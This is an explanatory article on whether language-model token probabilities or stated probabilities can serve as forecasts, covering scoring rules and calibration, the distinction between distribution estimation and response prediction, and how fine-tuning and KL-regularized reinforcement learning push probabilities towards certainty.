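# Using language-model output probabilities as forecasts: distribution estimation versus response prediction

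## What are the probabilities in a language model, and what would make one a forecast?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given some words, it assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that might come next. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. Their training text covers elections, medicine, sport and most other things people write about, so researchers and companies have begun to use the models' probabilities to estimate how likely it is that, for example, a bill will become law or an answer the model has just given is true.

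A language model's estimate of how likely an event is can be either the probability the model assigned to the word "Yes" before writing it or a number the model writes in its answer, such as "about 35%". The two numbers often differ, and researchers disagree about which of them, if either, measures how likely the event is.

### From scores to probabilities

The unit in which a language model reads and writes is the token, a word or a piece of a word. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, usually tens or hundreds of thousands of them. At every step the last layer of the network computes one score per token. Engineers call these scores logits, and a logit can be any number, positive or negative. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing by the total:

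p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a model's vocabulary has only three tokens, "Yes", "No" and "The", with logits of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives token probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Software usually returns the natural logarithm of each probability, called the logprob, which would be 0 for a probability of 1 and is −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41 for these three tokens.

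Whoever runs the model can also divide all the logits by a number, the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. A temperature of 0.5 raises the chance of writing "Yes" from 0.665 to 0.867, even though the question and the model are the same. At temperatures close to 0, sampling almost always picks the most likely token.

The probability of a longer string follows from the chain rule. Multiply the probability of the first token by the probability of the second given the first, then by the probability of the third given the first two, and so on:

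p(w₁ … w_T) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w_T | w₁ … w_T₋₁)

If "The" has probability 0.090, "bill" follows it with probability 0.5 and "passes" follows that with probability 0.4, the string "The bill passes" has probability 0.018. Each further token multiplies the result by a number no greater than 1, so long answers get tiny probabilities whatever they assert. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes the usual correction, which is to take the T-th root of the probability of a string of T tokens. Here, that gives 0.26. The correction makes short and long answers comparable, but 0.26 is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, not the probability of the string.

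### Three numbers for one question

Take the question "Will the legislature pass the housing bill by 30 June?"

The most direct method is to ask for a one-word answer and read off the token probability of "Yes". The model also assigns some probability to other openings, such as "The", so researchers often keep only "Yes" and "No" and rescale their probabilities to sum to 1. In the toy example, that gives 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.245), or 0.73.

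Sampling frequency is the share of runs that give a particular answer when the same prompt is run many times. Wagner and Abend (2026) note in *Express Your Doubts* that it can often stand in for token probabilities when a company hides them. For one-word answers at temperature 1, the substitution is sound apart from sampling noise. If the model's probability of "Yes" is 0.73, the share of "Yes" answers in a hundred runs will have a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

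The token probability of an answer cannot stand in for its sampling frequency when the model first writes a reasoning trace, the text it produces while working towards an answer. Each run produces a different trace. The sampling frequency averages over all of them, while the token probability of the final word depends on just one. If that trace ends with "so the bill will probably fail", "No" is almost certain to follow, and a token probability of 0.99 mostly measures how well the word fits the sentence before it.

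The remaining option is to ask the model for the probability directly. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) did this in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, using questions about future events from ForecastBench, a public benchmark. Their prompt asked for the probability that the answer was "Yes" and required exactly one decimal number between 0 and 1. A reply of "0.35" is a stated probability, but the tokens in that reply also have probabilities. A model might have a 40% chance of writing "0.35" and a 30% chance of writing "0.4", so repeated runs can give different numbers. Stated probabilities can also be inconsistent with each other. In separate chats, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro put a Democratic win in the 2028 US presidential election at 50% and a win by anyone else at 55%.

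All three numbers can differ even when the model is working properly. Suppose the information in a model's training text and prompt supports a 35% chance that a bill will pass. A model trained to give the best one-word answer should then write "No" in every run. Its token probability for "Yes" will be near 0 and its sampling frequency will be 0 out of 100, but its stated probability may still be 0.35. Wagner and Abend use the example of a biased coin. A person who wants to call as many tosses correctly as possible should say "heads" every time, even if heads comes up only somewhat more often than tails. A model that only continues news copy could produce a different figure, based on how journalists write about bills.

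### What makes a number a forecast

An event probability is how likely something is to happen or be true, given the information at hand. A bill's chance of passing might be 35% on Monday and 80% on Friday, after a committee vote, and both figures could have been right at the time. No single outcome can refute a forecast of 35%, because bills with that chance pass about one time in three.

A number counts as a forecast only if it refers to a defined event and someone can score it against what happened. "The housing bill will do well" is too vague to define an event, but "The legislature will pass the housing bill by 30 June, according to its official journal" is specific enough.

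*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduces Prophet Arena, a benchmark for language models' forecasts. Its events come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out according to what happens. Each event is divided into propositions that end as either Yes (1) or No (0). Before the outcome is known, every model receives the same news and market prices and writes a probability between 0 and 1 for each proposition, with a short rationale. The published evaluation covered 1,367 resolved events containing 72,136 propositions. Yang and colleagues warn against grading such forecasts by accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no calls, because future events are partly random. Accuracy also ignores the difference between 0.51 and 0.99, since both count as Yes.

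By these criteria, a token probability is already a forecast about text. It refers to a defined event, that the next token will be "Yes", and the first phase of training scores it against the token that actually came next. Reading it as a forecast about the legislature replaces that event with the outcome of the vote. Anyone can score the 0.73 against the vote, and it may do well, but there is disagreement about whether we have any reason to expect it to.

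### How to score a forecast

Calibration is agreement between probabilities and frequencies: of the claims given 70%, about 70% turn out true. It is a property of a set of forecasts and has no meaning for one forecast alone. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. One sorts the forecasts into bins (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), takes the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share that came true, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of forecasts in it:

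ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |share true in bin m − average forecast in bin m|

Ranking ability is measured separately, by the AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had been given a higher probability than a randomly chosen event that did not happen, with ties counted as half. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

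The Brier score and the log score are each calculated for every forecast and then averaged. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The log score, in the version where lower is better, is −ln(p) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. A forecast of 0.7 that a bill will pass gets a Brier score of 0.09 and a log score of 0.36 if the bill passes, and 0.49 and 1.20 if it fails.

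To see how the measures behave together, suppose that a legislature votes on twenty bills and passes eight. Ten of the bills had strong backing, and seven of those pass. Ten had weak backing, and one passes. Three forecasters gave these probabilities:

| Forecaster | Strong backing (7 of 10 pass) | Weak backing (1 of 10 passes) | Calibration error | AUC | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
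| Base rate | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 | 0.673 |
| Informed | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.150 | 0.468 |
| Overconfident | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.196 | 0.929 |

The first forecaster knows only that 40% of bills pass, and gives each of the twenty bills a 40% chance. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated but don't help anyone work out which bills to prepare for. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense make the same observation about a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time, and note that predicting the overall average is enough to push calibration error towards zero. A low calibration error alone is therefore weak evidence of forecasting skill. Calibration error also depends on the choice of bins. Putting all twenty bills into a single bin cuts the overconfident forecaster's error from 0.19 to 0.10.

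AUC has the opposite weakness, because it depends only on how a forecaster ranks the bills. The informed and overconfident forecasters rank them identically, so both score 0.81, even though the overconfident one is nearly certain that bills will pass when three in ten of them fail.

The Brier and log scores both rank the informed forecaster first, as they should, but they rank the other two differently. The overconfident forecaster beats the base rate on the Brier score but does much worse than it on the log score, because the log score penalizes confident errors more heavily. A forecast of 0.99 for a bill that fails receives a penalty of 0.98 on the Brier score, where the maximum is 1, and 4.61 on the log score, which has no maximum. Which ranking to prefer depends on how much damage a confident error does.

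The Brier score and the log score both give forecasters an incentive to report the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of an event is q and reports p. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the minimum is at p = q. If the forecaster believes the chance is 0.35, reporting 0.35 gives an expected score of 0.2275, while rounding down to 0 raises it to 0.35. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Accuracy gives no such incentive, because a forecaster who believes the chance is 0.35 does exactly as well by reporting 0.

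The same measures apply when the event is "this answer is correct". Many studies of language models' confidence use this kind of event, and a model can score well in them without being able to predict a vote.

### Who can still see token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters can be downloaded, can read every logit. A company that serves a model over the internet decides how much of this information users can see, and by late 2026 the best-known American companies had mostly stopped providing it.

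According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must drop requests for logprobs unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol lack that setting. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have it, so they can return logprobs, but only for answers given without reasoning first. In the previous generation, support was incomplete even with reasoning off. Users in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, found that several GPT-5 models returned the logprob of the token they had written but produced a server error when asked for two or more candidates. This matters for yes-or-no questions, because rescaling "Yes" against "No" requires both logprobs.

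Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide for developers who call Claude through OpenAI's software, says that requests for logprobs are ignored and that the corresponding field in the reply is always empty. The publisher O'Reilly reports that Anthropic has never provided logprobs. Users can still sample answers, one per request. Claude models from version 4.7 on reject temperatures below 1, which prevents users from accidentally distorting the answer frequencies by lowering the temperature.

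*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced logprobs for Gemini models on Google's cloud platform in July 2025. A later post on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* (J_Kvt), reported that the newer models no longer returned them, though Gemini 2.5 Flash did. The reply was that the omission was intended for all 3.X models.

Filbry and colleagues had models play Twenty Questions and measured the probability the models gave that each candidate animal fitted all the answers so far. For models without reasoning, they converted the logprobs of "Yes" and "No" to probabilities and rescaled these to sum to 1. For reasoning models, they used a different prompt and had the model state the probability. Using two methods is practical, but it makes the results harder to compare. Reasoning brought the models' beliefs much closer to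 what probability theory requires, and the change in method could account for some of that gain in this game. It is unlikely to account for all of it, because reasoning also helped in a second task, where the prompt asked the models to write out the full distribution.

Many developers regret the loss. O'Reilly counts log probabilities among the most useful signals of a model's confidence, which assumes that they measure confidence. Wagner and Abend reject that assumption. They argue that token probabilities describe which words a model is likely to produce and should not be read as the probabilities of events. Unless someone trains a separate probability estimator, they argue, the theoretically sound approach is to have the model state its probabilities in its written output.

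## How does estimating a distribution differ from giving the best answer?

Wagner and Abend start from a distinction in statistics. A program can be designed to estimate how often each outcome occurs or to give the one answer that will score best. These tasks call for different outputs even when the program has the same data and knowledge. Their example of a biased coin, here one that lands heads 70% of the time, shows why.

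### Learning the coin and calling the toss

Suppose someone tosses the coin 1,000 times, records 700 heads and 300 tails, and feeds the record to a program. Wagner and Abend use the term source distribution for whatever generates the training data. They write it p_S(y | x), the probability of an output y (heads or tails) given an input x (a toss of this coin). Distribution estimation is the task of learning a function p_θ(y | x) that comes as close to p_S as possible, where θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the model. The usual method is to choose the θ that minimizes the cross-entropy, which is the log score summed over the training examples:

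Σᵢ −ln p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

If the program gives heads a probability of p on every toss, the sum for this record is −700 ln p − 300 ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.7, the share of heads in the record. A perfect estimator reproduces whatever frequencies are in its data.

Often the data come from one distribution and the user wants to know about another. Wagner and Abend call the second the target distribution, and the task of estimating it target distribution estimation. For a language model that has learned about coins only from text, the source distribution is what people write about coin tosses, and they may write about heads more often than heads come up. Wagner and Abend cite an experiment by Gupta and colleagues (2025) in which models favoured heads even when the prompt described the coin as fair. If 80% of the tosses in the training text land heads, a model that estimates the text perfectly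 will answer 0.8. To correct that to the coin's actual rate of 0.7, it needs some knowledge of how the text differs from the coin.

Response prediction means returning a single output for each input, in this case "heads" or "tails" with no probability attached. The predictor's designer picks a loss, such as the share of wrong answers, and tries to minimize its expected value. Many predictors estimate a distribution and then apply what Wagner and Abend call a decision function, a rule that turns a distribution into one output. The most familiar rule is to pick the most likely outcome, and no other rule makes fewer errors if the estimated probabilities are correct.

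A decision function discards information about the distribution. "Heads" is the best guess for a coin that lands heads 51% of the time and for one that lands heads 99% of the time, so nobody can infer the probability of heads from the guess alone.

### The score decides which output is right

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and a program predicting each toss outputs "heads" with probability r and "tails" otherwise, independently of the result. Its chance of being right is 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r), or 0.3 + 0.4r. This rises with r, so the best policy is to output "heads" every time, which is right 70% of the time. Outputting "heads" with probability 0.7 is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. A language model that assigns "heads" its true probability of 0.7 and samples its answer is therefore 12 percentage points less accurate than one that always outputs "heads".

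The ranking reverses if the program has to report a probability and is graded by the Brier score. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so reporting the true probability gives the lowest expected loss. If the true probability is 0.7, reporting 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for reporting 1.

| Probability given to heads | Share of sampled calls that are right | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
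|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 58% | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.30 | infinite |

The best call can even be the less likely outcome if one kind of mistake is more expensive than the other. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a wrong call of "heads" costs $5, and a wrong call of "tails" costs $1. Calling heads then loses $1.50 per toss on average, and calling tails loses $0.70. A program trained on those costs should say "tails" every time, so someone who read its token probabilities as a forecast would conclude that the coin never lands heads.

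Giving the most likely answer is also a poor way to write a realistic record of 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The most probable sequence is 100 heads in a row, but a typical record has about 70 heads. Similarly, a fiction writer doesn't always choose the most predictable next sentence. Wagner and Abend cite a finding by Holtzman and colleagues (2020) that text generated by maximizing probability tends to be of low quality, and argue that this method treats writing as response prediction when writing calls for distribution estimation.

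Wagner and Abend use "second-order prediction" to mean giving the distribution itself as the answer. The program still returns one best response, but it chooses among reports such as "0.6", "0.7" and "0.8" instead of between "heads" and "tails". Under the Brier score, the best report is always "0.7". A model that does this well should therefore give the tokens of "0.7" a probability close to 1, and its estimate for the coin is the number it writes. Stated probabilities are second-order predictions, but the definition does not imply that a given model can produce good ones.

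### Matching uses to tasks

Wagner and Abend sort the uses of language models into three groups. They match each group to a task, a way of obtaining probabilities, and the kind of training text that would make those probabilities correct. The table below follows theirs and adds a last column for the coin example, again assuming that 80% of the tosses in ordinary writing land heads.

| Use | Task | Where to find the probability | Training text required | Ideal result for heads |
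|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing text | Distribution estimation | Token probabilities after an unfinished text | Ordinary writing | 0.8 |
| Answering questions | Response prediction | Token probabilities after an instruction, with or without worked examples | Answers from people or programs trying to be right | 1 |
| Modeling the world | Target distribution estimation | Token probabilities after an unfinished text | Complete and faithful reports of events | 0.7 |
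| Modeling the world | Target distribution estimation | Stated probability | Text that lets the model infer event probabilities | 0.7, written in the answer |

Token probabilities appear in three of the four rows and should differ in each. Pretraining on ordinary text targets the first row, and later training on instructions and rewards pushes a model towards the second. The third row depends on a condition that Wagner and Abend think training text does not meet outside toy settings, so they favor the fourth.

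The wording of a prompt can move a model from one row to another without any change in training. Wagner and Abend explain this by imagining the person who would have written the continuation. If the prompt implies a writer who watched the toss and always reports it accurately, "heads" should follow 70% of the time, because the coin lands heads 70% of the time. If it implies a writer who knows the coin's bias but has to guess the result, a rational writer would say "heads" every time. A perfect model of that writer's text should then give "heads" a probability of 1, even though it is only estimating a distribution of text.

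People often guess less rationally than that. In *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow*, Koehler and James (2014) describe their experiment with ten pairs of cups, each with one green cup and one red. A roll of a die with seven green faces and three red ones determined which cup in each pair hid a dollar coin. The participants knew this, and they kept the coins they found. The two most common strategies were to guess green all ten times and to guess green seven times and red three times, which psychologists call probability matching. When shown both strategies afterwards, more than 40% of the people who had matched picked all-green as the one that would earn more. Koehler and James suggest that people expect seven greens and three reds, which would be the right answer to a question about the whole series, and then use that expectation to make ten separate guesses.

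Probability matching is an old and common finding, and Vulkan (2000) reviewed the early experiments. *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice* (Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy, 2002) compares it with rational choice theory, under which people should eventually give the likelier answer every time. Wagner and Abend acknowledge in a footnote that people add randomness to their choices. This complicates the second row of their table. A model that imitated people who match would learn from their bad guesses to give "heads" a token probability of 0.7, which happens to be correct for the coin.

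### Two questions about the next word

The same distinction applies to guessing text. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Claude Shannon (1951) had a person guess a text one letter at a time, trying again after each mistake until the guess was right. In one run of 102 letters and spaces, the first guess was right 79 times and the second 8 times. Players do best by guessing letters in decreasing order of probability, so a player who is 95% sure of an E will guess it first, and so will a player who is only 30% sure if every other letter seems less likely. The guesses show how a player ranks the letters but not how probable the player thinks each one is, so Shannon could calculate only upper and lower bounds on the entropy of English, the average amount of information in a letter. *Evaluating the Human Language Model* gives these bounds as 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. It also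 describes an experiment by Cover and King (1978), who used a gambling game to have people assign a probability to every letter. In Wagner and Abend's terms, Shannon's players were doing response prediction and Cover and King's were doing second-order prediction.

Suppose that "are" follows the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet" 30% of the time, more often than any other word. A model that continues text well should give "are" a probability of about 0.3 and spread the rest over "were", "on" and other words in proportion to how often they follow. If the prompt instead quotes the fragment and adds "What word is most likely to come next?", the correct answer is "are", and a model that answers well should give it a probability near 1.

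Hu and Levy (2023) used this pair of prompts to introduce an experiment in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, but they expected the probabilities to agree. They wrote that a model that did the second task perfectly "should have identical probability distributions over the next word" in both cases. They were writing for linguists, some of whom had concluded from chatbots' answers to grammar questions that language models do not know much grammar. Hu and Levy wanted to know whether such answers were a fair test.

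Researchers compared direct measurements of probability with the results of three differently worded prompts. They tested three sizes of Google's Flan-T5, from 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models.

| Task | Items | Direct measurement | Prompted measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word | 384 simple factual sentences and 222 news items | Log probability of the true last word | The same, after a question or instruction about the next word |
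| Choose between two words | 395 pairs, such as "The archer released the arrow" or "interview" | Which word has the higher probability | The same, after a question or instruction that names both words |
| Judge a sentence alone | 735 pairs, with one grammatical sentence in each | Which sentence has the higher probability | Whether "Yes" or "No" is likelier when the prompt asks if one sentence is good English |
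| Choose between two sentences | The same 735 pairs | Which sentence has the higher probability | Which sentence's number, 1 or 2, is likelier as the answer |

Direct measurement almost always gave the best results. One exception was the smallest Flan-T5 model, which predicted last words best after an instruction. Another came from a preliminary test in Mandarin, where one GPT-3.5 model chose the grammatical sentence 80% of the time with prompts and 60% of the time by direct measurement. The correlation between direct and prompted results weakened as the task and the prompt moved further from plain next-word prediction.

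Hu and Levy suggest the gap may reflect what linguists call the difference between competence and performance. On this view, a model's sentence probabilities reflect its knowledge of the language, while its answers to questions also depend on whether it can access and report that knowledge. A wrong answer would then be only weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

Wagner and Abend think the comparison was mistaken. The bare fragment calls for distribution estimation and the question calls for response prediction, so they attribute the gap to an inherent difference between the two distributions rather than a deficiency of the models. They find the same mistake in an earlier paper of their own. That paper tested whether models assign consistent probabilities to spans of text, but it mixed probabilities from plain continuation with probabilities from an instruction to fill in a missing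 word.

### Does the difference in task explain the whole gap?

The difference between estimating a distribution and giving the best answer can explain the results for last words. Hu and Levy scored the models on that task by the log probability of the word that actually came next, and the log score heavily penalizes near-certain predictions that turn out wrong. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, a program that gives heads 0.99, because "heads" is the best answer, has an expected log score of 1.39, against 0.61 for one that gives 0.7 (lower is better), though both may have equally accurate information about the coin. The difference also makes the weaker correlations less surprising, since near-certain answers are poor evidence of how much more probability a model assigns to one word than to another when continuing text.

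This explanation fails for the choice between two words, because picking the likeliest option changes the size of the probabilities but leaves the same option on top. If a model gives "arrow" a higher probability than "interview" as a continuation, then "arrow" is also the right answer when the model is asked which word is more likely to come next, and both methods should have the same accuracy. Wagner and Abend note that a predictor's probabilities are guaranteed only to identify its top answer. That would matter if the top answer could be a third word, but these prompts named the two candidates, so a difference in accuracy must have another cause.

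The comparison is less clear when models judge sentences one at a time, because some of the gap could come from how the judgments were measured. The direct method only had to rank two sentences, while the prompts required a separate "Yes" or "No" for each. A model that favored "Yes" for every sentence would get half of these judgments wrong, even if it gave "Yes" a higher probability for the grammatical ones. When Hu and Levy put both sentences in the prompt, accuracy rose for every model that had been above chance.

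Later experiments found large differences between the options models assign higher probability and the options they choose when prompted. Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, tested three models of 7 billion parameters, each in a base version (trained only to predict text) and a version further trained to follow instructions. One set of sentence pairs swapped who did what to whom, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". The base version of the model Mistral gave the plausible sentence the higher probability in 82% of pairs, but chose it in 63% when a prompt asked which was more plausible. The instruction-trained version did better when prompted, at 84% against 73% by probability, but a differently worded prompt lowered its score to 50%, which is chance. The other two models, Falcon and MPT, performed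 at chance with every prompt, although they gave the plausible sentence the higher probability in 71% to 79% of pairs.

A sentence's plausibility is different from its probability, so a good answer to the question could sometimes depart from the sentence probabilities. But answering at chance is not good under any sensible score. Falcon and MPT seem to have had trouble with the questions themselves, as Hu and Levy's account would predict.

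Model size also affects which method is more accurate. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, repeated the comparison on 21 open-weight models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, using 1,048 pairs of sentences that differed in grammar. Direct measurement was more accurate for models below 70 billion parameters, and prompting was more accurate from 70 billion up. Across models and prompts, the two methods' choices had a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

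These results are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of Wagner and Abend's account, in which a model answers by applying a decision function to the probabilities it uses for continuing text. Such a model would make nearly the same choices under both methods. Song and colleagues also found that a model's prompted answers tracked its own sentence probabilities no better than those of a near-identical model, such as one trained from a different random starting point. A small advantage would be hard to detect, since near-identical models have very similar probabilities, but the weak agreement within each model is enough evidence against the simple account. Song and colleagues conclude that models use real knowledge when they answer questions about language, but that it is distinct from the knowledge they use to assign probabilities to sentences.

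Wagner and Abend's account does better on the task they were discussing, choosing the next word. In a second experiment, Song and colleagues had the models choose between two continuations of passages from Wikipedia and recent news, and the larger models were almost always right by either method. So for a question like the one about the cabinet keys, a large model will usually prefer the same word by both methods, and any difference in the probability it gives that word doesn't indicate a fault. Hu and Levy's explanation is still better when a small model gives a wrong answer about grammar or plausibility.

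## What does each phase of training do to the output probabilities?

Developers train a chatbot on several objectives in turn, and the objective determines whether the model should give "heads" a probability of 0.7 or close to 1. Pretraining rewards the model for matching the frequencies in its training text. Later phases reward it for giving the answers that people chose or that earned a high score. All the phases adjust the same parameters, so the finished chatbot's token probabilities reflect every phase.

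### Learning from text

Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to lower the cross-entropy on a very large collection of text. As with the record of 1,000 coin tosses, this loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) gives a simple reason to expect real training to get close to this. Take all the texts to which a model gives more than some threshold probability. Suppose their probabilities total 0.8, but they make up only 0.7 of the training data. Now multiply each of their probabilities by a factor s and rescale the probabilities of all texts to sum to 1. At s = 1, the loss rises with s at a rate of 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, so lowering s slightly would reduce the loss. Training that can make such a simple adjustment should continue until the two totals agree. This is a weak kind of calibration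 because it compares totals at only one threshold, and because it concerns how often texts appear in the training data rather than how often events happen.

A model that matches text frequencies will also make mistakes. Kalai and colleagues (2025) prove a lower bound on the error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Wagner and Abend object to an earlier version of this result, by Kalai and Vempala (2024), because it assumes that calibration is appropriate when a model generates answers. The objection applies less to the 2025 paper, which treats calibration as a by-product of pretraining. That paper also notes that a model could avoid errors by answering "I don't know" whenever it lacks a fact. Such a model would no longer match the frequencies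 of its training text.

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the cross-entropy loss but changes the data. The model learns from pairs of instructions and responses that developers wrote or selected for their helpfulness. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies of those responses, so fine-tuning makes the model certain only where the responses agree. Suppose the instruction is to call the toss of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. If everyone who wrote a response called heads, the probability of "heads" that minimizes the loss is 1. If they called heads 70% of the time (probability matching), it is 0.7, and if half of them declined to guess, it is at most 0.5.

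### Learning from rewards

In the next phase, the model writes answers, a program scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scorer is a second model trained to predict which of two texts a person would prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer and usually scores it 1 if correct and 0 if not.

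Wagner and Abend emphasize that a reward applies to a single output, not a distribution. Training on reward alone therefore pushes the model's probability of "heads" towards 1 in the coin example. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) make the general point in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if one output has the highest reward, the optimal model gives that output all its probability. This would be true even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and the model had tried every possible output.

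Developers often limit this effect by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. If the starting model gives output y the probability a(y) and the new model gives it q(y), the divergence is

KL(q‖a) = Σ q(y) ln [q(y) / a(y)]

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Training then tries to maximize

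J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β KL(q‖a)

where r(y) is the reward and β is a number the developers choose. A large β keeps the new model close to the starting one.

### The best trade-off between reward and penalty

This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation takes only a few steps. Taking β outside the sum and combining the logarithms gives

J(q) = β Σ q(y) ln [a(y) exp(r(y)/β) / q(y)]

Let Z be the sum of a(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs, and define a new distribution p*(y) = a(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Substituting it gives

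J(q) = β ln Z − β KL(q‖p*)

The first term does not depend on q, and the second is smallest when q equals p*. The optimal new probability is therefore proportional to the old probability times exp(reward/β). Korbak and colleagues point out that this has the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and exp(reward/β) as the evidence. But this evidence is about which outputs score well, so it adds no new information about how the coin lands.

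A call of heads earns 1 on some tosses and 0 on others, and the model cannot tell them apart in advance, so the reward to use is the expected one. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states the formula in this form. Heads has an expected reward of 0.7 and tails 0.3, which gives

odds of heads = (0.7 / 0.3) × exp(0.4 / β)

At β = 0.2 the exponential is 7.39, which raises the odds of heads from 2.33 to 17.2, or a probability of about 0.95. A model that calls heads with that probability scores 0.640 after the penalty, compared with 0.580 for one that stays at 0.7 and 0.629 for one that always calls heads.

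The table applies the formula to four coins, assuming that the starting model gives heads its true probability in each case.

| True and starting probability of heads | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.2 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.99996 |

In this ideal case, the trained model's probabilities would still show which coins are more biased, but they would badly overstate the bias. Someone who knew β and the rewards could calculate the original probabilities, but users of commercial models know neither.

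In practice, β is often lower than the values in the table. *PrAg-PO* (2026), a paper on training models to solve mathematics problems, calls 0.04 "substantially larger" than its usual setting. At β = 0.04, the model's probability of heads would end up at 0.99998 for the coin that lands heads 70% of the time. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.001 as an example of a low value and concludes that it leaves effectively one solution. At that setting, the probability would end up at 0.999999998 even for a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. These comparisons assume rewards between 0 and 1, because β affects the result only through its ratio to the reward.

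*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* draws the more reassuring conclusion from the same formula that the penalty prevents collapse, because the optimum never gives any option a probability of exactly zero. That is correct if collapse means zero probability, but it doesn't help a forecaster much. At β = 0.04, tails has a probability of about 1 in 51,000, even though it comes up three times in ten.

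### How real training departs from the formula

When a question has several equally good answers, the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same number, so their relative probabilities don't change. If a starting model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, the first should still be three times as likely after training. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that with rewards of 0 and 1, as β shrinks, the ideal result approaches the starting model with wrong answers filtered out and right ones kept in their original proportions.

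Real models often lose much more variety than that. Dymetman's main explanation is that the model may be unable to represent the ideal distribution. He demonstrates this with a tiny model that writes sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence gets a reward if its first and last digits match, which happens in 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The model chooses each digit based only on the one before it, so its choice of the last digit can't depend directly on the first. It can still get the reward reliably by repeating one digit. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, 97% was on 000 alone, although the ideal distribution gives about half its probability to the six rewarded sequences whose middle digit differs from the other two.

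A large language model can use all the text it has already written, so its limitations are harder to identify, and Dymetman presents his account as a qualitative prediction. The account is also less relevant to one-word answers, because any language model can represent a 70–30 split between "heads" and "tails". But the training algorithm can fail even when the model is flexible enough to represent the right distribution. In Dymetman's example, a version that could use both earlier digits still collapsed when β was small.

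The training recipe can also cause departures from the formula. Dymetman cites recent work that recommends dropping the penalty for models that write long reasoning traces, which removes the term that kept the coin's probability below 1. In RLHF, the reward is another model's estimate of human preferences, and Korbak and colleagues warn that training can exploit errors in that estimate. Training can also stop before it reaches the optimum, which would leave the probabilities less extreme than the formula predicts.

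Raising β can lower accuracy. In *PrAg-PO*'s experiments, a β of 0.04 delayed the collapse of training but gave considerably lower accuracy than the paper's own method, which varies the prompts. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found a similar trade-off. The penalty preserved some variety in the model's outputs, which kept falling without it, but made the model less accurate on its training problems.

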